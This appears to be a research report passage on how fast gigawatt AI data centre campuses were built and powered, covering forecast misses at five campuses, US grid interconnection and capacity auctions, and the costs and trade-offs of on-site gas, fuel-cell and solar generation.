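**New Carlisle.** Amazon put up the building shells well before it finished equipping them. Each building has about 57 MW of IT power, so the campus needed 15 running buildings to pass 1 GW of facility power. The roof of building 16 was complete by 26 September 2025, while crews were still installing generators for buildings 8 to 15. At the end of December only 11 buildings were running, and in February several generators for the next five still looked unfinished. Epoch AI estimates that those five opened around 23 March, about two months later than forecast. The cooling model does not work here, so the main check on Epoch AI's capacity estimate is an October 2025 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running. At 871 watts each, they would need 436 MW, about 9% more than Epoch AI's figure for the time.

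At least one report on the campus also exaggerated how fast it was built. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) described it as "fully operational" in October 2025, when seven of its 30 planned buildings were running. The article also said that construction began in September 2024 and that those seven buildings took seven months. Satellite images show that land clearing began in February 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the seven buildings were running by late June 2025, about 16 months later. Amazon's next large expansion is due in March 2028, when it plans to add 14 more buildings at once and bring the site to 1,925 MW.

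**Colossus 2.** SpaceX started with an existing building and cleared the land beside it in February 2025. The first group of chips was running by 19 October, less than eight months later. The site took about eight months to go from 200 MW to a gigawatt. In 2025 SemiAnalysis thought it could do this in three, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*.

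Cooling seems to have been the main obstacle. In January 2026 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, announced that the site had reached 1 GW. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling. The first large array of condensers was nearly finished, and two more were under construction. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that only 239 MW of IT power was running that month, and that the first array and a second group of chips began working around the start of April. Another 220,000 chips were added by mid-June, taking the campus past a gigawatt of facility power about four months late. The site depends mostly on its own gas turbines, although Musk said on 29 November that a new grid connection would add almost 1 GW (Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026)).

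**Fairwater Atlanta.** The delay here was short, but the site is smaller than Epoch AI expected. Microsoft was the first tenant to begin operating on a 615-acre campus built by the developer QTS in Fayetteville, Georgia (AJC's *Microsoft's newest AI 'superfactory' opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025)). The first two buildings were running by October 2025. Building 4 had its roof and mechanical equipment by mid-February but still seemed to be in testing in May. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* gives 14 June as the opening date of the last two buildings, about three months later than forecast. With all four buildings running, the site has 636 MW of IT power, and Epoch AI projects no further growth.

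In November 2025 Epoch AI called the site "borderline 1 GW", so its estimate for the four buildings must have fallen by about a quarter since then. Two more building shells are going up, but Epoch AI does not know whether Microsoft will use them. If Microsoft does, and they are the same size as the others, the site would have about 950 MW of IT power and more than 1.1 GW of facility power.

**Prometheus.** Meta has finished buildings at its campus in New Albany, Ohio, before getting the electricity to run them. It began the site as a conventional data centre in 2017 and changed its plans in early 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg chose to house tens of thousands of AI chips in tents and power them with plants that are not connected to the grid (Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase*).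 The tents went up quickly, and by 18 May 2026 five of the six in the southern group looked structurally complete, but crews were still building the gas plant next to them.

Capacity therefore stayed at 368 MW from January until the summer. On 31 August, infrared video from a drone showed hot roof vents on four of the six southern tents, while about 69% of the adjacent plant's turbine capacity was operating. Twelve more tents were finished in the north, where no turbines were running when a drone flew over earlier that month. Six of those tents were due to get power in November. The other six may not get power until a third gas plant is ready in July 2028, a date that Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* gives and calls conservative.

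The forecast for Prometheus also seems to have counted too many buildings. In April 2026 an industry expert told Epoch AI that five of the site's ordinary data centres and one tent did not contain the AI chips Epoch had assumed were there. Removing these buildings cut the campus's projected computing capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e. Even short-term forecasts were too optimistic. In September Epoch AI projected 785 MW of IT power by the end of October, but its estimate a month after that date was 676 MW.

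If the buildings under construction open on schedule, Prometheus will have 740 MW of IT power in January 2027 and 868 MW in July. Its facility power would pass 1 GW in January if its PUE is 1.4, or in July if its PUE is 1.2, which is 8 to 14 months later than forecast. It would not have 1 GW of IT power until July 2028.

**Abilene.** Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that thousands of people worked around the clock and that Crusoe had the first two buildings operating 12 months after vertical construction began, faster than any other project Cleanview had measured. One of the buildings may have taken slightly longer. Crusoe announced in September 2025 that the phase containing both was live, but Epoch AI estimates that only one was fully running then and that the other followed in late December.

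Later buildings took months to equip after they looked finished from outside. Buildings 3 and 4 seemed complete on 24 March 2026, but few cars were parked beside them, and Oracle's statement in April showed that neither was running yet. Epoch AI then moved its date for buildings 7 and 8 from July to November. The last four buildings all had roofs by 28 July. Buildings 5 and 6 were delivered in September, and the last two probably opened in November. The large substation was nearly complete by January, so the grid equipment on site was probably not the main cause of the delay. Fitting out the buildings, installing the chips and testing seem to have taken most of the time.

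The November date is uncertain because no company has confirmed it. Epoch AI noticed that building 8 looked about the same in March as building 3 had in September 2025, and assumed it would take the same seven months to open. But Epoch AI now thinks building 3 opened in late May, which makes the interval eight months and moves building 8's opening to about 24 November. The campus needs seven buildings to pass 1 GW of facility power if each has 147 MW. At 190 MW each, the top of the range of estimates, six would have been enough, and Abilene would have passed 1 GW in September.

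### Why the estimate for Colossus 2 rose in November

On 6 November, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 second in the world, with 946 MW of IT power. Three weeks later it raised the figure to 1,246 MW. SpaceX probably didn't build 300 MW in that time, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists the change as a revision, which it separates from construction progress. The list is generated automatically and doesn't give a reason for the revision.

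SpaceX's prospectus for its share sale describes the campus in stages. The first had about 110,000 Blackwell chips and 210 MW of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean the power of the servers. Adding 14% for shared equipment gives the 239 MW recorded for October 2025. With the same 14% added, another 110,000 chips with 220 MW bring the total to 490 MW, and the next 220,000, with just over 400 MW, bring it to 946 MW. In June, the cooling equipment on site looked sufficient for about 850 MW and the power plants for about 900 MW, which roughly supported that total.

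In November Epoch AI raised its estimate of the number of B300s, the newer of the two Blackwell chips at the site, from 330,000 to 474,700. At the rate implied by the prospectus, 400 MW for 220,000 chips, each chip needs 1,818 watts for its server, or 2,073 watts including the shared equipment. The additional 144,700 chips would therefore need 300 MW, which accounts for the entire increase in Epoch AI's power estimate.

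Some of these chips may have been running for months. In September, Morales reported figures for SpaceX's whole fleet that implied about 550,000 chips at Colossus 2, compared with 440,000 in Epoch AI's estimate at the time. If all 550,000 were running, the campus had already passed 1 GW of IT power too, with about 1.17 GW. That is a big assumption, because SpaceX was advertising the same number in January (3DTested), when only about a fifth of those chips seem to have been in use.

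The revision does not affect the date when Colossus 2 passed 1 GW of facility power, since 946 MW of IT power was already enough. But without the revision, New Carlisle would be the only campus above 1 GW of IT power, and only by 37 MW.

### How late the campuses were

New Carlisle was two months late, and Colossus 2 and Abilene were each about four months late. The median delay for the five campuses is about four months, counting Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta as later still.

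The true delays may have been a little shorter, because of the gaps between satellite images. New Carlisle crossed the threshold between 9 February and 23 March. Colossus 2 crossed it between early April and mid-June, so it could have been only two months late.

A four-month delay is short compared with the total construction time, but long compared with the time that was left when Epoch AI published its forecast on 4 November 2025. New Carlisle was then about ten weeks from the middle of its forecast month, and it took almost twice that long. Colossus 2 took a little over twice as long as forecast from the same date, and Abilene took about 1.4 times as long. Three cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that forecasts further ahead could miss by more than four months. Fairwater's Wisconsin campus was almost two years from its expected completion at the time of the forecast, and that date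 has already slipped eight months, from September 2027 to May 2028.

Colossus 2 took about 15 months to go from the first land clearing to 1 GW of facility power, compared with 25 months for New Carlisle and 29 for Abilene. SpaceX had planned on 12 months for Colossus 2 (Epoch AI). It was still much faster than the other two, but it had the advantage of starting with an existing building.

The record also shows how much capacity a single campus can gain in a year. Between the forecast and the end of November 2026, nearly 13 months, the additions in IT power were:

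| Campus | IT power added |
|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,007 MW |
| Abilene | 721 MW |
| New Carlisle | 639 MW |
| Prometheus | 600 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 315 MW |

Of the five campuses, only Colossus 2 gained a full gigawatt, and that figure includes the November revision. Together the five added about 3.3 GW. A company that wants to add several gigawatts of IT power in a year therefore has to build at several large campuses at once, or rent from others that are doing so.

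### Why these five are a biased sample

All five campuses had at least one building running when Epoch AI made its forecast. They had land, permits, some electricity and a customer, so they had already overcome most of the problems that can stop a project altogether. Epoch AI's database leaves out projects that have not broken ground, and Epoch AI chose the campuses closest to a gigawatt from those that remained. A delay of two to four months is therefore a reasonable allowance for a campus that is partly open, but not for one that has only been announced.

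In April 2026 Epoch AI counted seven American sites in OpenAI's Stargate programme, with more than 9 GW of planned facility power in total. Abilene, with 1.2 GW of that, was the only one running any capacity. Crews in New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan were still working on foundations, and at Lordstown, Ohio, they had cleared some land but had not visibly begun a large data centre. Abilene's very fast construction is a poor guide to the programme's pace. Cleanview now argues that Stargate's data centres are taking longer than those of OpenAI's competitors.

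Many projects never reach land clearing. Some are "phantom data centers", whose developers request electricity without firm plans to build (GlobeSt). Totals of announced capacity may include such projects, but a sample of campuses with working buildings excludes them.

Another bias could make Epoch AI's forecasts look worse than they are. The five campuses were on the list because they had the earliest predicted dates, and an overoptimistic estimate is more likely to produce an early date. Fairwater Atlanta may be an example, since it would not have been on the list if Epoch AI had estimated its size correctly. Forecasts for sites chosen another way might be somewhat more accurate, provided the sites are as far along as these five were.

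## Getting a gigawatt from the electricity grid

A new gigawatt campus can run on grid power only if the region has enough power plants to meet demand in the busiest hour of the year and enough lines and transformers to carry the electricity to the site. Most American grids have spare power on an ordinary day but are short of capacity at the peak, and they often lack a strong enough connection where a developer wants to build.

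### What one more gigawatt requires

Grids store little electricity, so planners must build for the highest demand they expect. PJM Interconnection, the largest US grid operator, covers 13 states and Washington, DC. It aims to run short of power no more than once in ten years. For the year from June 2028, that standard requires 20% more installed power plant capacity than the forecast peak, to allow for breakdowns and extreme weather, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). A data centre that draws 1 GW at the peak therefore needs about 1.2 GW of power plants.

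PJM also discounts each plant's capacity according to how well the plant is likely to perform when the grid is under strain. After the discount, that 1.2 GW counts as about 940 MW of accredited capacity, the measure PJM uses to report its auction results.

A region with plenty of power plants may still be unable to deliver the electricity, because every line and transformer has a thermal limit, the most power it can carry without overheating. One overloaded transformer can be enough to delay a campus. According to Song and colleagues, grid operators generally subtract the capacity they have already promised from a component's thermal limit, then compare the remainder with the most power a new customer might draw during the annual peak.

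### From request to power-up

The developer first asks the local utility for a connection, specifying the size, place and date. Engineers simulate the grid with the new customer attached, including cases where a line or transformer has failed, and list the upgrades the grid would need. The developer and the utility then agree on who pays. The utility acquires land, orders equipment and builds. After joint tests, the site can draw power.

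The study can take about nine months in some regions, but construction usually takes much longer. Song and colleagues estimate that grid work takes 5 to 10 years, about three times as long as building the data centre. Their figures for the whole process, from planning to connection, vary widely. The last column applies them to a project that starts in December 2026.

| Region | Typical wait | Connected by |
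|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, Tokyo | 10 years | End of 2036 |
| Virginia, London, Frankfurt | 7 years | End of 2033 |
| Atlanta | 5 years | End of 2031 |
| Singapore | 4 years | End of 2030 |
| Sydney | 3 years | End of 2029 |
| Dallas | 2.5 years | Mid-2029 |
| Mumbai | 2 years | End of 2028 |

These are regional figures, and a company that can choose among many sites may find a substation with spare capacity. But even in Dallas, a typical project that starts now would get grid power too late to meet a 2027 or 2028 target. Most of the grid capacity that arrives by then will come from requests that developers made years ago.

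### Why queues overstate demand

Under a first-come, first-served rule, a developer gains by applying early, even without a customer or the money to build, and by applying in several places. A company that wants one 500 MW campus and asks four utilities for a connection adds 2 GW to the total capacity requested, of which at least 1.5 GW will never be built. Each utility still has to study its request, and the grid operator may plan power plants for all four.

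Many operators have therefore changed to "first-ready, first-served", which gives priority to applicants who can show they have land, money and permits. Britain made the change in 2025, and Germany and Texas followed in 2026, according to Song and colleagues.

PJM keeps no queue for large customers. It relies on utilities to report how much demand they expect, and in September 2026 twelve of them presented new figures, mostly for data centres. PJM (2026) now reviews how likely each project is to materialise. The utilities' estimates can change a great deal in a year. ComEd, which serves northern Illinois, told PJM to expect 11 GW of additional demand by 2040, which was 6 GW more than it had submitted a year earlier, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). (FERC is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate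 transmission and wholesale power.)

### PJM: two auctions short of the target

PJM buys capacity through auctions in which power plant owners promise to be available during a future year. In July 2026 it held the auction for June 2028 to May 2029. The auction and the utilities that supply themselves provided 149,182 MW of accredited capacity, 6,831 MW less than the required 156,013 MW. The previous auction fell about 6,500 MW short. These were the first two auctions in PJM's history in which the region as a whole missed its requirement (PJM, 2026).

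Even with the shortfall, PJM has about 190 GW of installed capacity for a forecast peak of about 166 GW, a reserve margin of 14.7% instead of 20%. This does not mean that PJM expects blackouts, but the chance of running short is higher than its standard allows. Meeting the standard without new plants would require cutting peak demand by about 7.3 GW, roughly the demand of seven gigawatt campuses.

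The price reached the cap of $325 per megawatt-day, compared with $29 for the year from June 2024. At that price, a data centre drawing 1 GW at the peak would pay about $110 million a year for capacity. The increase is serious for a factory or a household, but the data centre's annual bill is well under 1% of the cost of building and equipping it. High prices alone will therefore do little to discourage AI companies. Howland (2026) reports in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* that PJM's market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres.

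The auction brought in only 525 MW from new or upgraded plants, down from 774 MW in the previous auction and 2,668 MW in the one before. One reason for so little new supply is the price cap, since the price would have been about $555 without it, according to POWER Magazine's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*. Another is that PJM held the auction 23 months before the delivery year instead of the usual three years or more, which leaves little time to build a plant.

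PJM now plans a one-time purchase of the missing capacity, with bids opening on 1 March 2027 and contracts of up to 15 years. It would pay an average of at most $555 per megawatt-day and allocate the cost according to growth in large customers' demand (PJM, 2026). Analysts at the bank BNP Paribas doubt that this is enough to get a gas plant built at $3,000 per kilowatt. Their doubt is reasonable because 15 years at $555 comes to about $3.04 million per megawatt, barely more than the construction cost of $3 million before interest, although the plant would also earn money by selling electricity.

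The purchase may be much smaller than planned. After utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers, analysts at Jefferies said PJM might need only 630 MW, according to Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). If lower forecasts account for the whole change, expected peak demand fell by about 6.6 GW within a few months.

Utility Dive reported that Jefferies had interpreted an earlier cut to PJM's forecast as a sign of delayed projects, not weak demand. This matters to a builder because delayed campuses will need the same power a year or two later. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* that errors in PJM's own model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. If they are right, part of the shortfall may come from the model. However, their firm, SemiAnalysis,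 sells a rival model.

In one forecast, PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, 30 GW of it from data centres. About 15 GW of power plants have retired since 2022 (PJM, 2026). Even if half of the expected data centres never open, PJM will need far more new capacity than its recent auctions have brought in.

### Texas: a long queue and stricter rules

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. By late 2025 it had more than 200 GW of connection requests from large customers, mostly data centres. Its record demand was 85.5 GW, in August 2023. The world's AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so most of the Texan requests cannot be for sites that will open this decade.

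Texas responded with a 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, that covers customers of 75 MW or more. They must pay at least $100,000 for the initial study, show that they control the site, and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. Large sites that connect after 2025 must also have equipment that lets the utility cut their power in an emergency. ERCOT can order some of them to switch to their backup generators when a shortage is near.

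Song and colleagues report that ERCOT already screens for duplicate applications, charges large customers for grid upgrades, and gives priority to sites that bring their own power. PJM was still planning or discussing all three measures. ERCOT also requires data centres to stay connected through brief voltage disturbances. If several gigawatts of computing switched to backup power at once, the sudden drop in demand could destabilise the grid.

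ERCOT has no capacity auction, so it has no shortfall figure to compare with PJM's. Power plants there earn money by selling electricity, at prices that rise steeply when supply is tight. This exposes Texas to more risk if new plants open late, but a developer there does not have to wait for a multi-state operator to agree on who pays for reserves.

### The federal orders of June 2026

On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify their rules for large customers or propose new ones. The orders cover sites of at least 50 MW that connect to lines above 69 kilovolts. They do not apply to ERCOT, which is largely outside FERC's authority, or to utilities outside the six regions, such as those in most of the Southeast. FERC left open a separate proceeding that could lead to a general rule (White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify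 interconnection rules*).

FERC wants operators to finish connection studies in 60 to 90 days. Customers would have to commit to a minimum payment, backed by collateral, so that other users do not pay for upgrades to serve a data centre that never opens. Operators would also have to offer interim service, which lets a site draw power when the grid has spare capacity, before the upgrades are finished.

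A faster study saves months at most. It does not shorten the years a utility needs to build a line or the long wait for a large transformer. Interim service could help more, because it lets a campus open before the upgrades are finished.

Five of the operators filed their proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM proposed to study new power plants and new large customers together and to finish in one year instead of two (PJM, 2026). John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, a group for companies that buy electricity, objects that a single queue would slow both down (Miller, 2026, *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*). Studying plants and customers together makes technical sense because a power plant beside a data centre can reduce the need for new lines, but one stalled project could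 delay many others. FERC still has to rule on the plan.

### Hyperion: power plants for one customer

Meta's Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, needs more power than the local grid had available. Its utility, Entergy Louisiana, is building three gas-fired plants with a combined capacity of 2,262 MW, two near the campus and one in the south of the state. Entergy applied for permission in late 2024, and the Louisiana Public Service Commission approved the plants 4–1 in August 2025. The first two were due in late 2028 and the third in 2029.

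If Louisiana needed the same 20% reserve as PJM, the three plants could support a site drawing about 1.9 GW at peak. At a peak PUE of 1.2, that is about 1.6 GW of IT power. Meta has said Hyperion could eventually reach 5 GW, which would require much more generation than the commission approved in 2025.

The first plant opens about four years after the application, even with a willing utility, a single large customer and a commission that decided in less than a year. Most of that time is for obtaining the turbines and building the plant. A company that signed a similar agreement today would be unlikely to get power from it before 2030.

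Regulators also had to settle who pays if Meta leaves. The plants were expected to cost about $3.2 billion. Meta's 15-year contract with Entergy is meant to cover the plants' cost during that time, and Meta must make further payments if it ends the contract early. But gas plants typically run for 30 years or more. Spreading the cost evenly over 30 years would leave about $1.6 billion unpaid when the contract ends. If Meta did not renew and Entergy found no other large customer, households and businesses could have to pay the rest. They also share the cost of a transmission line, roughly $550 million.

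Entergy answered that Louisiana would need new plants anyway, to replace old ones and supply growing industry. That may well be true of one plant, but it is less certain for more than 2 GW in a state without many other customers of that size. The minimum payments that FERC now wants would protect other customers if a data centre never opens, but they do not by themselves settle what happens in year 16.

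### Connecting sooner by using less at the peak

A data centre that agrees to reduce its draw when the grid is strained may not have to wait for new power plants. Suppose a region can reliably serve 100 GW, and existing demand exceeds 99 GW in only 40 hours a year, averaging 99.5 GW in those hours. A new campus with a constant draw of 1 GW would push demand over the limit in those 40 hours, by an average of 0.5 GW. If the campus cuts its use by the excess, it gives up 20,000 megawatt-hours a year out of a possible 8.76 million, or 0.23%. It can run at full power for the other 8,720 hours, and the region does not have to build anything to meet its peak.

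A Duke University study, *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), made this calculation for most of the United States using records of hourly demand. It found room for 76 GW of new demand, about 10% of the national peak, if the new customers gave up an average of 0.25% of the electricity they could use in a year. The figure rose to 98 GW at 0.5% and 126 GW at 1%. Song and colleagues cite the first result but incorrectly describe the 0.25% as a share of annual peak demand. For a 1 GW site, 0.25% is 21,900 megawatt-hours a year, equivalent to shutting down for about 22 hours or running at three-quarters power for about 88 hours.

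These figures are an upper estimate of how much new demand a grid could accept quickly. They are based on a comparison of total demand with past peaks, which does not show whether local lines could carry the power to particular sites. Flexibility helps little where the nearest substation is too small. The estimate also includes spare grid capacity across the whole country, but developers want much of their capacity in a few places, such as northern Virginia.

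Losing 0.25% of the computing from a gigawatt of IT power wastes about $13 million a year, despite the usual objection that AI chips are too expensive to leave idle. The servers and networks cost $26 billion, or $5.2 billion a year over five years, so the loss is less than the cost of one day. Waiting a year for a full connection loses as much computing as 400 years of such cuts, and earlier power is worth a great deal of money to an AI company.

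The objection is stronger when the cuts are long or unpredictable. A training run uses thousands of chips in step, so shutting down some of them can stop the rest. A cloud company may also have promised its customers uninterrupted service. Epoch AI describes arrangements in which a data centre substantially reduces its load 1 to 5% of the time, or up to 438 hours a year. According to PJM's chief operating officer, Stu Bressler, data centres are also making winter shortages more of a concern in PJM, because their steady demand brings the winter peak closer to the summer one. A cold spell can last for days, much longer than a typical battery can supply a campus.

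The operator can often avoid stopping all work by slowing the chips, postponing training, sending users' requests to another region, or drawing on batteries and backup generators. Large companies with many campuses can do this more easily than a developer with one.

Regulators may be a bigger obstacle than chip costs. PJM proposed to connect large customers quickly if it could first cut power to those that had not brought matching new generation. In October 2026 FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). A voluntary version has better prospects, since FERC's June orders call for services designed for flexible customers. Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, already has one.

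### Will power limit American AI this decade?

The argument that the grid will limit how fast data centres can be built rests on how slowly grids add capacity. PJM forecasts 30 GW of demand from new data centres between 2024 and 2030. Meeting it would require about 28 GW of accredited capacity, but PJM's last three auctions brought in about 4 GW from new and upgraded plants. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy said the latest auction result shows that the system fails to bring new capacity online (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*). Developers have applied to connect 811 generation projects to PJM, totalling about 220 GW, but such applications can overstate future supply, just as data centre applications overstate demand.

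Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. American AI data centres were then using about 5 GW, roughly 1% of the country's average generation. Reaching the 20 to 30 GW expected by late 2027 would add 15 to 25 GW of demand, well below the 76 GW that the Duke study found the grid could absorb with small cuts in demand at the peak. AI companies can also outbid almost any other customer for electricity, and they can build their own plants where connecting to the grid takes too long.

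The two sides are partly describing different things. PJM's shortfall is in reliable supply for one region in the hour when supply is tightest, while Epoch AI's comparison covers the whole country over a year. A national surplus is of limited use to a campus in Virginia, but most campuses could be built elsewhere.

Epoch AI has the better argument for the next two years. Power will delay some campuses and move others, as it has already delayed Meta's Prometheus, but the country has enough capacity for the projects under construction if grid operators let them connect flexibly or bring some of their own supply. The outlook for 2028 to 2030 is much less certain. By then AI data centres could have used up the easiest connections, and further growth would depend on power plants and transmission lines that utilities have to order now, before they know which of the data centres in their forecasts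 will be built.

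## Generating power on site

A company that cannot wait years for a grid connection can build its own power plant beside the data centre. SpaceX did this for Colossus 2, assembling nearly 1.8 GW of gas turbines in about a year, but it ran them without air permits and now faces a federal lawsuit over the pollution. Most companies building at this scale have also chosen gas. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) finds that solar panels with batteries would be cheaper in most of the United States once a developer counts the value of opening sooner. This result assumes that a gas plant takes twice as long to build as a solar one, and SpaceX built its gas plant much faster than the paper assumes.

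On-site generation can be temporary or permanent. In the phased design by Ghosh and colleagues, the operator keeps a smaller set of turbines as backup after the site is connected to the grid.

### What a month's delay costs

Newkirk and colleagues value lost time at the market rent for AI chips. An H100 rents for about $2.40 an hour, so a company that can't get that much value from a chip would do better to rent it out. In their model 100,000 H100s need 131 MW of facility power, so 1 GW would serve about 763,000. A month has 730 hours:

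763,000 × 730 × $2.40 = $1.3 billion

Other estimates are somewhat lower. According to Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, Cleanview estimates that AI data centres bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, or $0.8 billion to $1 billion a month per gigawatt. Anthropic's compute bill in early 2026 also works out at about $0.8 billion a month per gigawatt of IT power.

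A company loses the full amount only if it has already bought the chips and can't use them elsewhere. Servers and networks for a gigawatt cost about $26 billion, or $430 million a month over five years, so a company that can postpone buying them would reduce its net loss to between $0.4 billion and $0.9 billion a month.

If electricity cost 10 cents more per kilowatt-hour, a 1 GW site running constantly would spend an extra $73 million a month. Opening one year earlier would cover that extra cost for 5 to 12 years.

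### Turbines, fuel cells and solar panels

The table compares the main options for a site that draws 1 GW at its peak. The last column allows for equipment that is out of service.

| Option | Time to get power | Cost | Fuel or land | Plant to install |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | About 4 years or more | $1,400 to $3,000 per kW to build | Gas | About 2 GW |
| Small gas turbines and engines | 18–24 months for new turbines, less for rented ones | $0.25 to $0.30 per kWh at 10–20 MW, less in larger plants | Gas | About 1.2 GW |
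| Fuel cells | Months for small orders | — | Gas | Slightly over 1 GW |
| Solar with batteries | About 2 years | $0.27 per kWh in West Texas | At least 16,700 acres | At least 4 GW of panels |

Large turbines produce hundreds of megawatts each. Many large plants are combined-cycle, which means they save fuel by using the turbine's exhaust heat to make steam and drive a second generator. Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years for large turbines, although one maker has reported delivering in 36 months. GE Vernova, one of the three main makers, told investors in December 2025 that its orders and reservations would reach about 80 GW by the end of the year. It planned to raise production to 20 GW a year by mid-2026 and 24 GW by 2028. At 20 GW a year, those orders and reservations would take four years to fill. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, another of the three, said in 2025 that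 it aimed to double its output within two years. Even with these expansions, a company that orders a large turbine now would not get it in time for 2027.

The construction costs in the table come from two cases in the previous section. Entergy's three plants for Meta's Hyperion campus work out at about $1,400 per kilowatt, and analysts at BNP Paribas assumed $3,000 for a new plant in PJM's region.

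Small turbines, many of them adapted from aircraft engines, produce a few tens of megawatts each, and some arrive on trailers. Piston engines are usually smaller still. A developer can start the first units while waiting for the rest. Small turbines burn more gas per kilowatt-hour than a combined-cycle plant, so their running costs depend heavily on the price of gas. In the model by Newkirk and colleagues, each $1 increase in the gas price per million British thermal units (Btu) adds about 1.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $100 million a year for a constant 1 GW. The costs in the table assume a gas price of $7.70 per million Btu in eastern Colorado.

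Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, and they emit very little nitrogen oxide, a main cause of smog. They come as factory-built modules, so a large site loses little power when one fails. Bloom Energy, the best-known supplier, promised in 2025 to deliver fuel cells to Oracle's data centres within 90 days. Bloom planned to have the capacity to make 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. At that rate, a one-gigawatt campus would use half a year's production. Newkirk and colleagues leave fuel cells out of their comparison but suggest that they could power a solar site in the few hours when its batteries run out.

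Solar panels need no fuel but a lot of land. In a sunny place, panels average about a quarter of their maximum output over the year, so a constant 1 GW requires at least 4 GW of panels. Newkirk and colleagues assume 4.17 acres per megawatt, at which 4 GW of panels would cover about 16,700 acres, about 19 times the area of the Abilene site. Batteries would have to store at least 14,000 megawatt-hours to get through a 14-hour winter night.

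Long cloudy spells matter more than total sunshine, because the site has to keep running through the worst one. Newkirk and colleagues compare two places with almost the same annual sunlight. Solar power with batteries costs $0.21 per kilowatt-hour at a dry site in Colorado but $0.61 at a foggy one in northern California.

### How many turbines a gigawatt needs

A site without a grid connection needs spare turbines, because some will always be broken or under maintenance. The table shows how many turbines would keep shortages to a few hours a year if each turbine is out of service 5% of the time and outages are independent.

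| | 30 MW turbines | 500 MW turbines |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for 1 GW | 34 | 2 |
| Installed | 41 | 4 |
| Installed capacity | 1.23 GW | 2 GW |
| Expected shortage | 7 hours a year | 4 hours a year |
| Power left when one too many fails | 990 MW | 500 MW |

With 41 small turbines, a shortage begins only when eight are out at once. The site then loses 1% of its power, and the operator could keep working by slowing the chips slightly. With four large turbines, a shortage cuts the site's power by half. Installing only three large turbines would require 500 MW less generating capacity but increase the expected shortage to about 64 hours a year.

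Turbines produce less power in hot weather, so a hot site needs more of them. If heat cut each small turbine's output by 10%, the site would need 38 running instead of 34, or 45 in total with the same seven spares. All these figures are for 1 GW of facility power. A gigawatt of IT power needs 1.2 to 1.4 GW of facility power, which takes roughly 1.5 to 1.7 GW of small turbines before allowing for heat.

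Spare turbines don't help if the gas supply fails, so Newkirk and colleagues give their gas-powered site enough diesel generators to run everything. A grid connection can also provide this backup, which is partly why developers with their own power plants still want one.

Training creates a further problem for gas plants because thousands of chips start and stop work together. Each eight-chip server can change its power draw by thousands of watts within milliseconds. Turbines can't respond that quickly, so operators add batteries to absorb the swings. SpaceX uses large Tesla batteries called Megapacks for this at its Memphis sites.

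### Colossus 2 and the turbines in Mississippi

The power plant for Colossus 2 is in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from the data centre in Memphis. According to Gaffney, xAI (now part of SpaceX) brought in portable gas turbines because the local grid could not supply enough electricity as soon as the company wanted it. xAI began running 18 turbines in the summer of 2025 and had 57 by June 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

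By July, state regulators counted 69 turbines with a capacity of about 1,775 MW. Epoch AI estimated the campus's IT power at 946 MW in June, or about 1,300 MW of facility power, so SpaceX had about a third more generating capacity than it seemed to need. The margin may have been smaller, because Epoch AI has since raised its estimate of the number of chips at the site.

The company could move this quickly because it did not wait for an air permit. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI it did not need one. According to News From The States, the regulator's reasons were that the turbines were "mobile", since they sat on trailers, and "temporary", since they would run for less than 12 months.

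The civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. The complaint, summarised in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026), alleges that the companies installed turbines without permits between August and December 2025 and had at least 27 by April, with a capacity of at least 495 MW. Those turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The NAACP wants the court to order pollution controls and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

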